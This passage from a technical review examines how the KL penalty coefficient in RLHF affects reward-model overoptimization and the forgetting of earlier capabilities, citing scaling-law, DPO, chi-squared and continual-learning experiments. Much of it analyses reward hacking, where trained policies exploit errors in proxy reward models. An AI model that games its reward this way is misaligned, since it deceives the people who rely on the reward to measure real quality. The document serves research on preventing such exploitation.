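The researchers also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method, the gold reward followed $d(a-bd)$, where $a$ and $b$ are specific to best-of-$n$. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL limit that suits one method won't suit the other.

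### What changing beta did

Nearly all of these runs had no KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* varied the penalty in a separate test, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against drift. A larger penalty made drift level off earlier, so the run ended at an earlier point on that curve. The researchers compared this effect to early stopping.

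For the same amount of drift, penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward than unpenalized runs, but not a measurably higher gold reward. Because this widened the gap between the two rewards, the researchers left the penalty off in their other experiments.

If this result holds generally, beta isn't essential for limiting exploitation. A developer could control exploitation by choosing when to stop training, and choose beta for some other purpose. The penalty still has a practical advantage because it can keep KL from growing further during a run. Without it, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadrupled the KL. With either method, the developer needs a gold reward or fresh human judgments to find the peak.

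The researchers warned that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default PPO settings. They also couldn't explain why PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. The sweep covered only one policy size and one proxy size, and its gold reward came from a model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues collected human ratings for InstructGPT at several values of beta. The sweep is good evidence that a KL penalty sometimes only slows optimization, but weak evidence that this is always the case.

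### How much drift the preference data can support

The 2022 experiments also varied the amount of preference data, without finding a simple rule for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, gold rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. A fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy with a drift of at most $K$ can then gain at most

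$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. First, raising the mean of a bell curve by $s$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $s^2/2$ nats, so a divergence of $K$ nats can raise it by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Second, the data are limited. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the developer has no information about any others. Even a policy that always found the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve would gain only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations.

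Drift beyond about $\log(pM)$ therefore can't increase the gain further. Ten times as much data raises that threshold by only 2.3 nats. With $p=1$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain by about 10%.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-$n$ sampling, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for this proxy. The results clearly show that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns, but they don't determine the exact formula.

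None of these tests trained a policy with reinforcement learning. They used best-of-$n$ and a direct approximation of the KL-regularized optimum, which reweights 8,192 sampled responses per prompt by their exponentiated proxy rewards. The best-of-$n$ tests reached a KL of only about 8 nats. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently, so $\log(pM)$ isn't a suitable KL target for a PPO run.

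The theory also helps explain why the gold reward falls in practice. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy harder can stop raising the expected gold reward, but can't lower it. The gold reward falls only if the reward model is overconfident about responses its data provides little information about, and the right beta depends on how overconfident it is.

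### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the policy itself defines a reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. It puts this reward into the usual loss for training a reward model on pairs of responses:

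$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

As before, $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Training uses a fixed dataset, and the policy generates no responses of its own.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logarithmic loss with a quadratic loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as drift increased. With weak penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

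The effect of a given beta depended on the method and the model. IPO generally drifted less than DPO at the same beta, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimization. The smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones and got worse almost immediately.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems general, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain.

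DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one vote for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one for $y_2$ over $y_1$. The loss is lowest whenever the policy treats $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally, whether it gives each of them half the probability or moves almost all of the probability to $y_3$, which nobody rated.

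In DPO, beta can't prevent probability from moving to responses outside the data, because it scales the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Predicting a preference with 90% confidence requires a difference of 22 at a beta of 0.1 and 4.4 at a beta of 0.5. A higher beta reduces the required difference, but both responses can still lose probability. In a small simulated environment, Rafailov and colleagues saw probability move to unseen sequences at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

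### Reward errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a reward model's rare, extreme errors can matter more than its average error in determining whether a KL penalty can control exploitation. They write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and examine how quickly large values become rare among the reference policy's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$, and light-tailed otherwise.

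If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Moving 1% of its probability to rewards above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15 and gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Moving 0.001% to rewards above a million raises the average by about the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. When the extreme rewards come from errors, the gold reward hardly changes.

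With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, the same two changes would each raise the average reward by about 10 and add about 10 nats of KL divergence. Making the exploit rarer and more extreme would no longer reduce the KL divergence needed for the same gain in average reward.

Raising beta doesn't solve the heavy-tailed problem. The optimal policy would multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, but for a heavy-tailed reward the average of that factor is infinite at every beta, so the objective has no maximum. A KL target, such as the one in Ziegler and colleagues' controller, doesn't help either, because the policy can gain unlimited proxy reward within any positive target. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this result, in which proxy reward grows without limit but gold reward doesn't improve. They add that other policies also score highly, and that training might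 not find the catastrophic ones.

They also prove a favourable result for the case where the gold reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy's gold reward then grows without limit as beta approaches zero, so a weak penalty is enough.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve on 16,000 responses written by a Llama 2 chat model. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also roughly followed a bell curve, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

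This suggests that neither reward model has the extreme errors that would defeat a KL penalty. But the search was far from exhaustive, and results for two reward models are weak evidence about the rewards used for other tasks. Rewards with fixed limits, including the 0-or-1 rewards common in mathematics training, cannot have such extreme errors.

Light tails alone don't explain why the gold reward still fell in the OpenAI runs. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on the quality of the response. In one of their examples, the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but noisy for middling responses and exact for all others. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive. Selecting harder for the proxy never raises quality above middling, even though all the errors are light-tailed.

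### Chi-squared penalties

Some researchers conclude that KL is the wrong measure of distance for this job. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly than the chi-squared divergence when a policy favours outputs the reference almost never produced. In the earlier example, where an exploit's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the KL is 2.8 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 249. If the exploit's probability had started at one in a million, the KL would be 6.2 nats and the chi-squared divergence about 250,000.

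The chi-squared divergence also connects directly to the reward model's accuracy. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the trained policy's responses is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

No similar bound uses only KL and the mean squared error. In the heavy-tailed example above, the change with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the change with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million. A chi-squared penalty would penalize the more extreme exploit more, as it should.

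Huang and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, χPO, which changes one line of DPO and in effect combines the two penalties. They prove that the amount of data needed to compete with a good policy depends on how well the data covers that policy. In existing guarantees for KL-based methods, that amount depends on how well the data covers every policy the model could represent, including bad ones. The proof for χPO assumes that people's choices follow the same model of preferences that reward models use.

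In the earlier two-prompt example, the flawed proxy scores an exploit above a good response on the training prompt. Switching from a KL to a chi-squared penalty can change how much probability the exploit gains from its higher score. With a KL penalty, the optimal ratio of new to old probability rises exponentially with the reward, whereas with a chi-squared penalty of weight $\lambda$ it rises linearly, by $1/(2\lambda)$ per unit of reward, and is zero for low-reward responses.

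| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.10 |
| KL penalty, beta 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, beta 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 2.3 | −0.42 |
| Chi-squared penalty, weight 0.051 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.91 |

At the same KL of 2.3 nats, the gold reward is 0.91 with the chi-squared penalty and −0.42 with the other, so KL alone can't predict exploitation when the form of the penalty changes. The example favours chi-squared because the exploit starts out 99 times rarer than the good response. If the good response were the rare one, a chi-squared penalty would hold it back instead.

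The chi-squared policy never gives the ordinary response, which the reference gave 90% of the time. A KL penalty with any positive beta would have left that response some probability. Losing it is harmless on this prompt, but it is a drawback if the developer also wants the penalty to preserve the reference's range of behaviour. A penalty that limits exploitation better can therefore preserve less of that range, even on the training prompts.

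### Setting the weight from the proxy's quality

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) arrives at the chi-squared divergence from a definition of reward hacking. It defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive on the behaviour of a base policy, which serves as the reference. Reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do.

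Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an uncorrelated remainder. Optimization can raise the average of that remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Subtracting the worst case gives

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

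A policy that makes the right-hand side positive is certain to beat the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the weight on the penalty in the proxy's original units as $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation. With $\sigma=1$, the weight is 0.87 for a correlation of $r=0.5$, 0.44 for $r=0.9$ and zero for a perfect proxy.

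This is the clearest available rule for setting the coefficient to limit exploitation, but it does not take other tasks into account. A developer who followed it would weaken the penalty as the reward model improved, whether or not the policy was losing pretrained capabilities. The rule is hard to apply because $r$ depends on the true reward, which is unknown.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to measure divergence between occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that each policy encounters over time. A small change in steering can put a car in a very different place, but a penalty on individual actions may barely change. This distinction matters less for a single written response, where the token penalties add up to the KL between whole responses. It should matter more for agents that act over many steps.

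They tested both changes in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. Penalties on occupancy measures gave a higher true reward than penalties on actions in every environment. Chi-squared penalties were usually less sensitive than KL penalties to the choice of coefficient, and often gave a higher true reward.

### Whether staying close fixes a wrong objective

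Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to relying on any limit of this kind. If the proxy reward is wrong, maximizing it within a smaller KL distance is still "a constrained optimization against a misspecified objective". The penalty limits the damage but leaves the error in place, so they would rather correct the reward.

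The usual reply is that the size of the error isn't fixed, because a policy that stays close keeps the reward model on the kind of text it learned from. Wang and colleagues prove an inequality that supports this reply. Let $h$ be the size of the reward model's error on a response. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\le\frac1\lambda\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big).$$

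The last term depends only on the reference policy, so training changes the bound only through drift. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last term is infinite and the bound is useless, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' result.

Even with light tails, the protection is weak at the KL distances common in reinforcement learning. If the errors on the reference's responses are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the same argument limits the average overestimate to $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This limit is $s$ at 0.5 nats and $6.3s$ at 20 nats. At 20 nats, a policy's whole gain could in principle come from errors, though it need not. The text may also still look much like the reference's, since 20 nats over a 200-token response is only 0.1 nats per token.

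The two kinds of error in the 2022 scaling-law paper help to settle the dispute. Wang and colleagues' objection is strongest for the first, random noise in the scores, which is present even on responses from the reference policy. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, with a quarter of the variance of a normally distributed gold reward, then 80% of any proxy gain is real at every distance from the reference policy. A penalty can't raise that share and isn't needed to keep it from falling. The reply to Wang and colleagues is strongest for the second kind, failure on unfamiliar text, which grows as the policy drifts and which a penalty does limit.

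Their experiments show how much the choice of training reward matters at a similar KL distance. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small proxy reward model, with no KL penalty, and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. With one method, which scores each policy by its worst plausible reward, the gold reward peaked at 0.79 at a KL distance of 33.3 nats. With their own method, which scores each policy by its worst plausible shortfall from the best alternative, it peaked at 1.43 at 32.5 nats. Plain PPO reached 1.20 at 27.2 nats, and GRPO reached 1.27 at 38.8 nats.

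So changing the training reward moved the curve of gold reward against drift, whereas changing beta in the OpenAI sweep only moved the stopping point along it. Wang and colleagues didn't include PPO or GRPO with a tuned KL penalty, so they haven't shown that a corrected reward beats a good choice of beta. Their method also uses KL to measure drift from the reference, and it allows for larger reward errors as that drift grows. They therefore accept the main point of the reply without putting a KL penalty in the objective.

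Collecting new labels during training can also change the curve, as can methods such as reward ensembles and gradient regularization. If a developer retrains the reward model $k$ times at equal distances, the 2022 formula predicts an extra gold reward of $b\,d\log k$. With $b=0.4$, $d=4.5$ and four rounds, that would add about 2.5 to a gain of 1.8. The researchers didn't test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The prediction also illustrates why a beta tuned for one reward model may be too strict after new labels improve that model.

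## How the coefficient affects retained capabilities

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of whether a larger beta preserves earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning had made early versions of InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, so they tried two remedies, raising beta and continuing to train on pretraining text.

### Two sweeps in InstructGPT

Training on pretraining text adds a term to the objective:

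$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much weight training gives to predicting such passages. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for each reinforcement learning episode, or about two million in a full run.

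The table gives scores out of 100 at the default beta of 0.02, with a few solved examples in each prompt. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and DROP tests reasoning about numbers in a passage.

| Model size and benchmark | GPT-3 | RL only | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, SQuAD | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| 1.3 billion, DROP | 25.4 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| 175 billion, SQuAD | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
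| 175 billion, DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion, French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" varied the KL and pretraining coefficients on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A pretraining coefficient of 20 or more restored performance on SQuAD and DROP. Larger values lowered the reward model's score on held-out prompts, but human ratings hardly changed. A value of 27.8 worked well at every model size up to 175 billion parameters.

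The other sweep left out the pretraining text and raised beta as high as 2.0, which is 100 times the default. The regressions on SQuAD and DROP remained, and the reward, which reinforcement learning was meant to raise, fell sharply. A beta of 2.0 is a strong penalty, because at the optimum a one-unit advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by only 1.6.

The reference policy in this sweep was the pretrained GPT model, whereas the standard recipe used a supervised fine-tuned one. This rules out the explanation that the penalty failed because it preserved damage from fine-tuning. But if the policy started from the fine-tuned model, as in the standard recipe, the penalty had to pull it back toward GPT-3, which may be harder than keeping it where it was. Some of the reward was also lost because the pretrained model was never good at following instructions. The sweep therefore doesn't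 show what a beta of 2.0 toward the fine-tuned model would have done.

The mix of prompts helps explain why even a strong penalty can fail to preserve capabilities. When contractors sorted the customer prompts used for the reward model, only 2.6% were questions to answer from a supplied text. Suppose the reinforcement learning prompts had the same mix and all of that 2.6% resembled DROP. Average drift on DROP could then be up to 38 times the average drift in training. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the optimal policy at a beta of 2.0 would drift by 0.125 nats on the training prompts, which allows up to 4.8 nats on DROP. Under the bound given earlier for old tasks, that much drift would permit a loss of accuracy of any size. The real prompts resemble DROP less than this assumes, because few customers write prompts in the format of a benchmark.

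Ouyang and colleagues also varied beta with the pretraining text included, this time collecting human ratings. The ratings were best at a beta of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2.

Together, the two sweeps come close to separating the two jobs, because they suggest that neither pretraining text nor beta can do both. Adding the text did not make a beta of 0 acceptable, and no tested value of beta repaired SQuAD and DROP without the text.

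These results don't fully separate the coefficient's two jobs, though, because one sweep measured benchmark scores and the other measured human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues also didn't report benchmark scores across values of beta when training included the pretraining text. The low ratings at a beta of 0 don't prove exploitation either, since a loss of variety or coherence could also have lowered them.

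Mixing in pretraining text did not always restore lost capabilities. Without solved examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 13.1 on DROP after reinforcement learning alone and 15.2 with the text, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. It also brought back some unwanted behaviour. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, reinforcement learning alone raised the smallest model's share of truthful and informative answers from 19% to 52%, but with the text the share was only 29%. The largest model kept most of its gain, scoring 69% with the text and 75% without it.

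### Removing the penalty over seven visual tasks

More recent experiments mostly compare one value of beta with zero. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text as input, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. They used GRPO with a beta of 0.01 and repeated the sequence with no KL term.

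After training on all seven tasks in sequence, GRPO averaged 60.0% accuracy with the KL penalty and 59.5% without it. On each of the first four tasks, which the model had the most time to forget, the two versions finished within 0.2 points of each other. Supervised fine-tuning on the same sequence ended at 54.0%. It lost an average of 10.4 points from its best score on each task, compared with 2.3 points for GRPO with the penalty.

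Lai and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty mostly keeps training stable and isn't the main reason reinforcement learning preserves performance on earlier tasks. Without it, training on the last three tasks was unstable, and they had to restart from the previous task's checkpoint several times before it converged. The 59.5% comes from runs that succeeded after these retries, so a developer who removed the penalty and trained only once might do considerably worse.

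Lai and colleagues' results on general benchmarks are more favourable to the KL penalty. They tested the final models on MMMU (questions about images in many academic subjects), MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions in text) and POPE (questions about whether an object appears in an image). When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, the three scores averaged 62.1 for the original model, 63.7 after training with the penalty and 57.2 after training without it. Most of the gap between the two trained models comes from POPE, where the model trained with the penalty scored 88.5 and the one trained without it scored 74.2. Lai and colleagues note that the model trained without the penalty hallucinated notably when it reasoned.

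When the prompt asked for a direct answer, the average was almost the same with the penalty (59.1) as without it (59.7). One possible reason is that the training prompts in both runs asked for reasoning. The penalty limited changes in how the model reasoned about images, so it could protect other tasks that required the same kind of reasoning, but it had less effect on direct answers. This fits the argument that a KL penalty protects behaviour close to what the training prompts elicit. But each condition has only one reported result, and one of them involved restarts, so the fall on POPE could also be due to an unstable run.

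Chen and colleagues likewise found that KL regularization doesn't explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. They attribute the difference to training on the model's own responses. Lai and colleagues point instead to how GRPO computes its updates. If every response in a group earns the same reward, the reward part of the update is zero, so the model isn't pushed toward answers far beyond its present ability. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's original internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly.

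These explanations address why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, not whether a larger beta would reduce the forgetting that remains. A KL penalty could reduce that forgetting even if the penalty is not the main cause of the difference between the two methods.

### A harder sequence of tasks

Luo and colleagues suspected that the tasks in such experiments were too easy to retain. Lai and colleagues' datasets were two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining data might have included similar material. Luo and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning) from five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the model, before fine-tuning, scored poorly and gave the correct answers relatively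 low probability.

Qwen3-VL models were trained on the five tasks in order, using GRPO either without a KL penalty or with a KL coefficient (beta) of 0.04. The table compares accuracy on each task just after the model learned it with accuracy on the same task at the end of the sequence, averaged over the tasks.

| Model size | Beta | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
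| 2 billion | 0 | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 points |
| 2 billion | 0.04 | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 points |
| 4 billion | 0 | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| 4 billion | 0.04 | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |

These numbers are more favorable to the penalty than Luo and colleagues' own conclusion that it doesn't reliably protect old tasks. The penalty reduced the average loss on old tasks by about 40% at both model sizes, roughly as expected if drift on the new task predicts forgetting, as *RL's Razor* reports. With the penalty, the larger model learned less than one point less of the new task, and its final accuracy was 3.7 points higher. The smaller model learned 7.1 points less, and its final accuracy was 2.0 points lower.

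Nearly all of the difference in the penalty's effect between the two model sizes comes from navigation, where an answer counts only if the entire shortest path is correct. At the end of the sequence, the larger model got 32.7% of these problems right with the penalty and 15.3% without it. The smaller model got 4.4% right with the penalty and 17.1% without it. On the other four tasks, the penalized runs scored 0.3 points higher for the larger model and 0.7 points higher for the smaller one, too little to mean much. A conclusion about whether the penalty helps overall therefore depends on one task with about 500 test problems.

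The same task shows a weakness in measuring forgetting as a drop from peak accuracy. Just after training on navigation, the smaller model scored 25.9% with the penalty and 54.8% without it. The penalized model then lost fewer points (21.5 against 37.7) but a larger share of its score (83% against 69%). A large beta can therefore seem to reduce forgetting only because the model learned less in the first place.

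The ablation is also weak evidence about pretrained capabilities, since it measures retention of tasks the model had just learned. Luo and colleagues did use established benchmarks outside the sequence to test models trained with GRPO and no penalty. The average score fell from 50.1 to 43.9 for the 2-billion-parameter model, from 59.5 to 53.1 for the 4-billion model and from 59.7 to 55.0 for an 8-billion model. They didn't report the same tests for the penalized runs, so it is unclear how much of this decline a beta of 0.04 would have prevented.

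Without a KL penalty, Luo and colleagues' two smaller models lost less than four points on POPE, and the largest gained almost eight. So dropping the penalty doesn't always cause the sharp fall in POPE that Lai and colleagues saw, which makes the instability of their run a more likely explanation.

### KL penalties in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised experiments have no reward to exploit, so any benefit from the KL penalty must come from retaining capabilities or learning the task better. These results may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses and usually forgets less even without the penalty.

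*Towards Continual Learning* gives detailed results for the Qwen3-8B sweep mentioned earlier. The researchers trained all the model's weights on worked solutions to financial or scientific questions, with a reverse KL penalty for diverging from the original model. They measured the model's earlier abilities by averaging its scores on five benchmarks, covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. The original model averaged 78.0.

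| KL weight | Finance accuracy | Earlier abilities after finance | Science accuracy | Earlier abilities after science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 | not in the sweep | not in the sweep |
| 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 | 81.7 | 62.5 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 | 79.7 | 60.1 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 | 75.9 | 64.3 |

On finance, a stronger penalty reduced both accuracy on the new task and retention of earlier capabilities. With a weight of 0.1, the model solved none of the programming problems and 14% of the grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 24% and 42% with no penalty. On science, retained capabilities scored 1.8 points higher with the strongest penalty than with the weakest, but accuracy on the new task was 5.8 points lower. Programming improved from 60% to 77%, while instruction following and general knowledge got worse.

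In principle, a penalty for diverging from the original model shouldn't make a model lose more of its original abilities, so the finance result looks more like training that went wrong than a trade-off between learning and retention. At each token, the imitation loss trains the model toward the word in the written solution, while the penalty pulls it toward the original model's prediction given the same text. If the solutions are unlike anything the original model would write, those predictions may be a poor guide to how it behaves on its own prompts. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers didn't isolate the cause.

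Even the largest weight in the sweep was also fairly weak. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the written solution always contains that token. Let $p$ be the new model's probability for it. Minimizing the imitation loss plus a reverse KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac{1}{\lambda p}.$$

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best value of $p$ is 0.9996, so the penalty has little effect. The best value falls to 0.48 with a weight of 1 and 0.17 with a weight of 10. In the sweep, weak penalties on finance and science solutions didn't protect other abilities. The sweep doesn't show what a penalty strong enough to change the model's preferred token would have done, though the model would also learn much less from the solutions under such a penalty.

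Other supervised work had better results with similar KL coefficients. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that coefficients of 0.001 to 0.01 substantially reduced forgetting but also somewhat reduced learning. The models were trained with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

### Why the results differ

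The results disagree partly because there were different amounts of forgetting to prevent. In Lai and colleagues' sequence, the average score rose about 13 points, from 49.5% for the original model to 62.3% for its best scores during GRPO training. On MRCL, the 4-billion-parameter model gained about 25 points without a penalty, rising from 34.5% to 59.3%. Luo and colleagues also used a learning rate five times higher. Bigger changes to the model leave more room for forgetting. If a run with a penalty loses only 2.3 points, comparing it with an unpenalized run can show a large protective effect only if removing the penalty makes forgetting far worse.

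The results also differ in how closely the test resembles the training. The penalty seemed to help most on visual questions answered with the same kind of reasoning as in training. It failed on SQuAD and DROP when the training prompts were mostly customer requests to write or brainstorm something. An experiment described earlier fits this pattern, since it applied the penalty to generated examples of the old tasks and fully preserved performance on them. Beta may still help retention, but these results suggest that its effect depends on which prompts the penalty covers, and that raising it can't make up for missing prompts.

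The choice of reference model explains less. Ouyang and colleagues used the pretrained model, and the supervised sweep used the model from before fine-tuning. Both models had the abilities in question, but neither penalty preserved them. The reference may matter more when a model is trained on a sequence of tasks. Luo and colleagues describe the penalty as measuring distance from the policy before the current task. By the fifth task, that policy has already forgotten part of the first four, and the penalty keeps the model close to it. A fixed reference from before the whole sequence would still have the pretrained abilities, but penalizing distance from it would discourage the model from keeping what it learned from the earlier tasks.

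The direction of the KL penalty may also affect retention. InstructGPT and the supervised sweep both used reverse KL. GRPO usually uses the K3 estimator, which behaves much like a token-level forward KL, and only the GRPO experiments showed some sign of protection. This agrees with the theoretical case for forward KL in retention. But the pattern is only suggestive, because the GRPO experiments also used different models, tasks and tests, and none of these researchers varied the direction alone.

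Experiments on reward model exploitation have traced how the gold reward rises and falls as drift grows. For retention in reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT sweep comes closest to an equivalent curve, but it covers only two benchmarks and one small model. Lai and colleagues tested one positive value of beta (0.01), as did Luo and colleagues (0.04). Those results can show whether a typical penalty helps, but not whether retention improves steadily with beta, levels off, or improves only once the model has almost stopped learning.

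## Whether drift from the reference predicts forgetting

Several experiments compare forgetting with drift, regardless of the size of the penalty. If forgetting were a function of drift, as the gold reward is, a coefficient that controlled drift could limit both reward model exploitation and forgetting. *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal at MIT, makes the strongest case for this. It found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets of everything else.

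### One curve for several training methods

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. They used the same prompts for supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss on the unrelated benchmarks. With supervised fine-tuning, larger gains on the new task came with more forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores.

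The same difference appeared in OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot. It learned to pick up a can in simulation, and the test of forgetting was whether it could still open and close drawers.

None of these reinforcement learning runs, for language or robots, used a KL penalty (beta was zero), so something else kept the models close to where they started.

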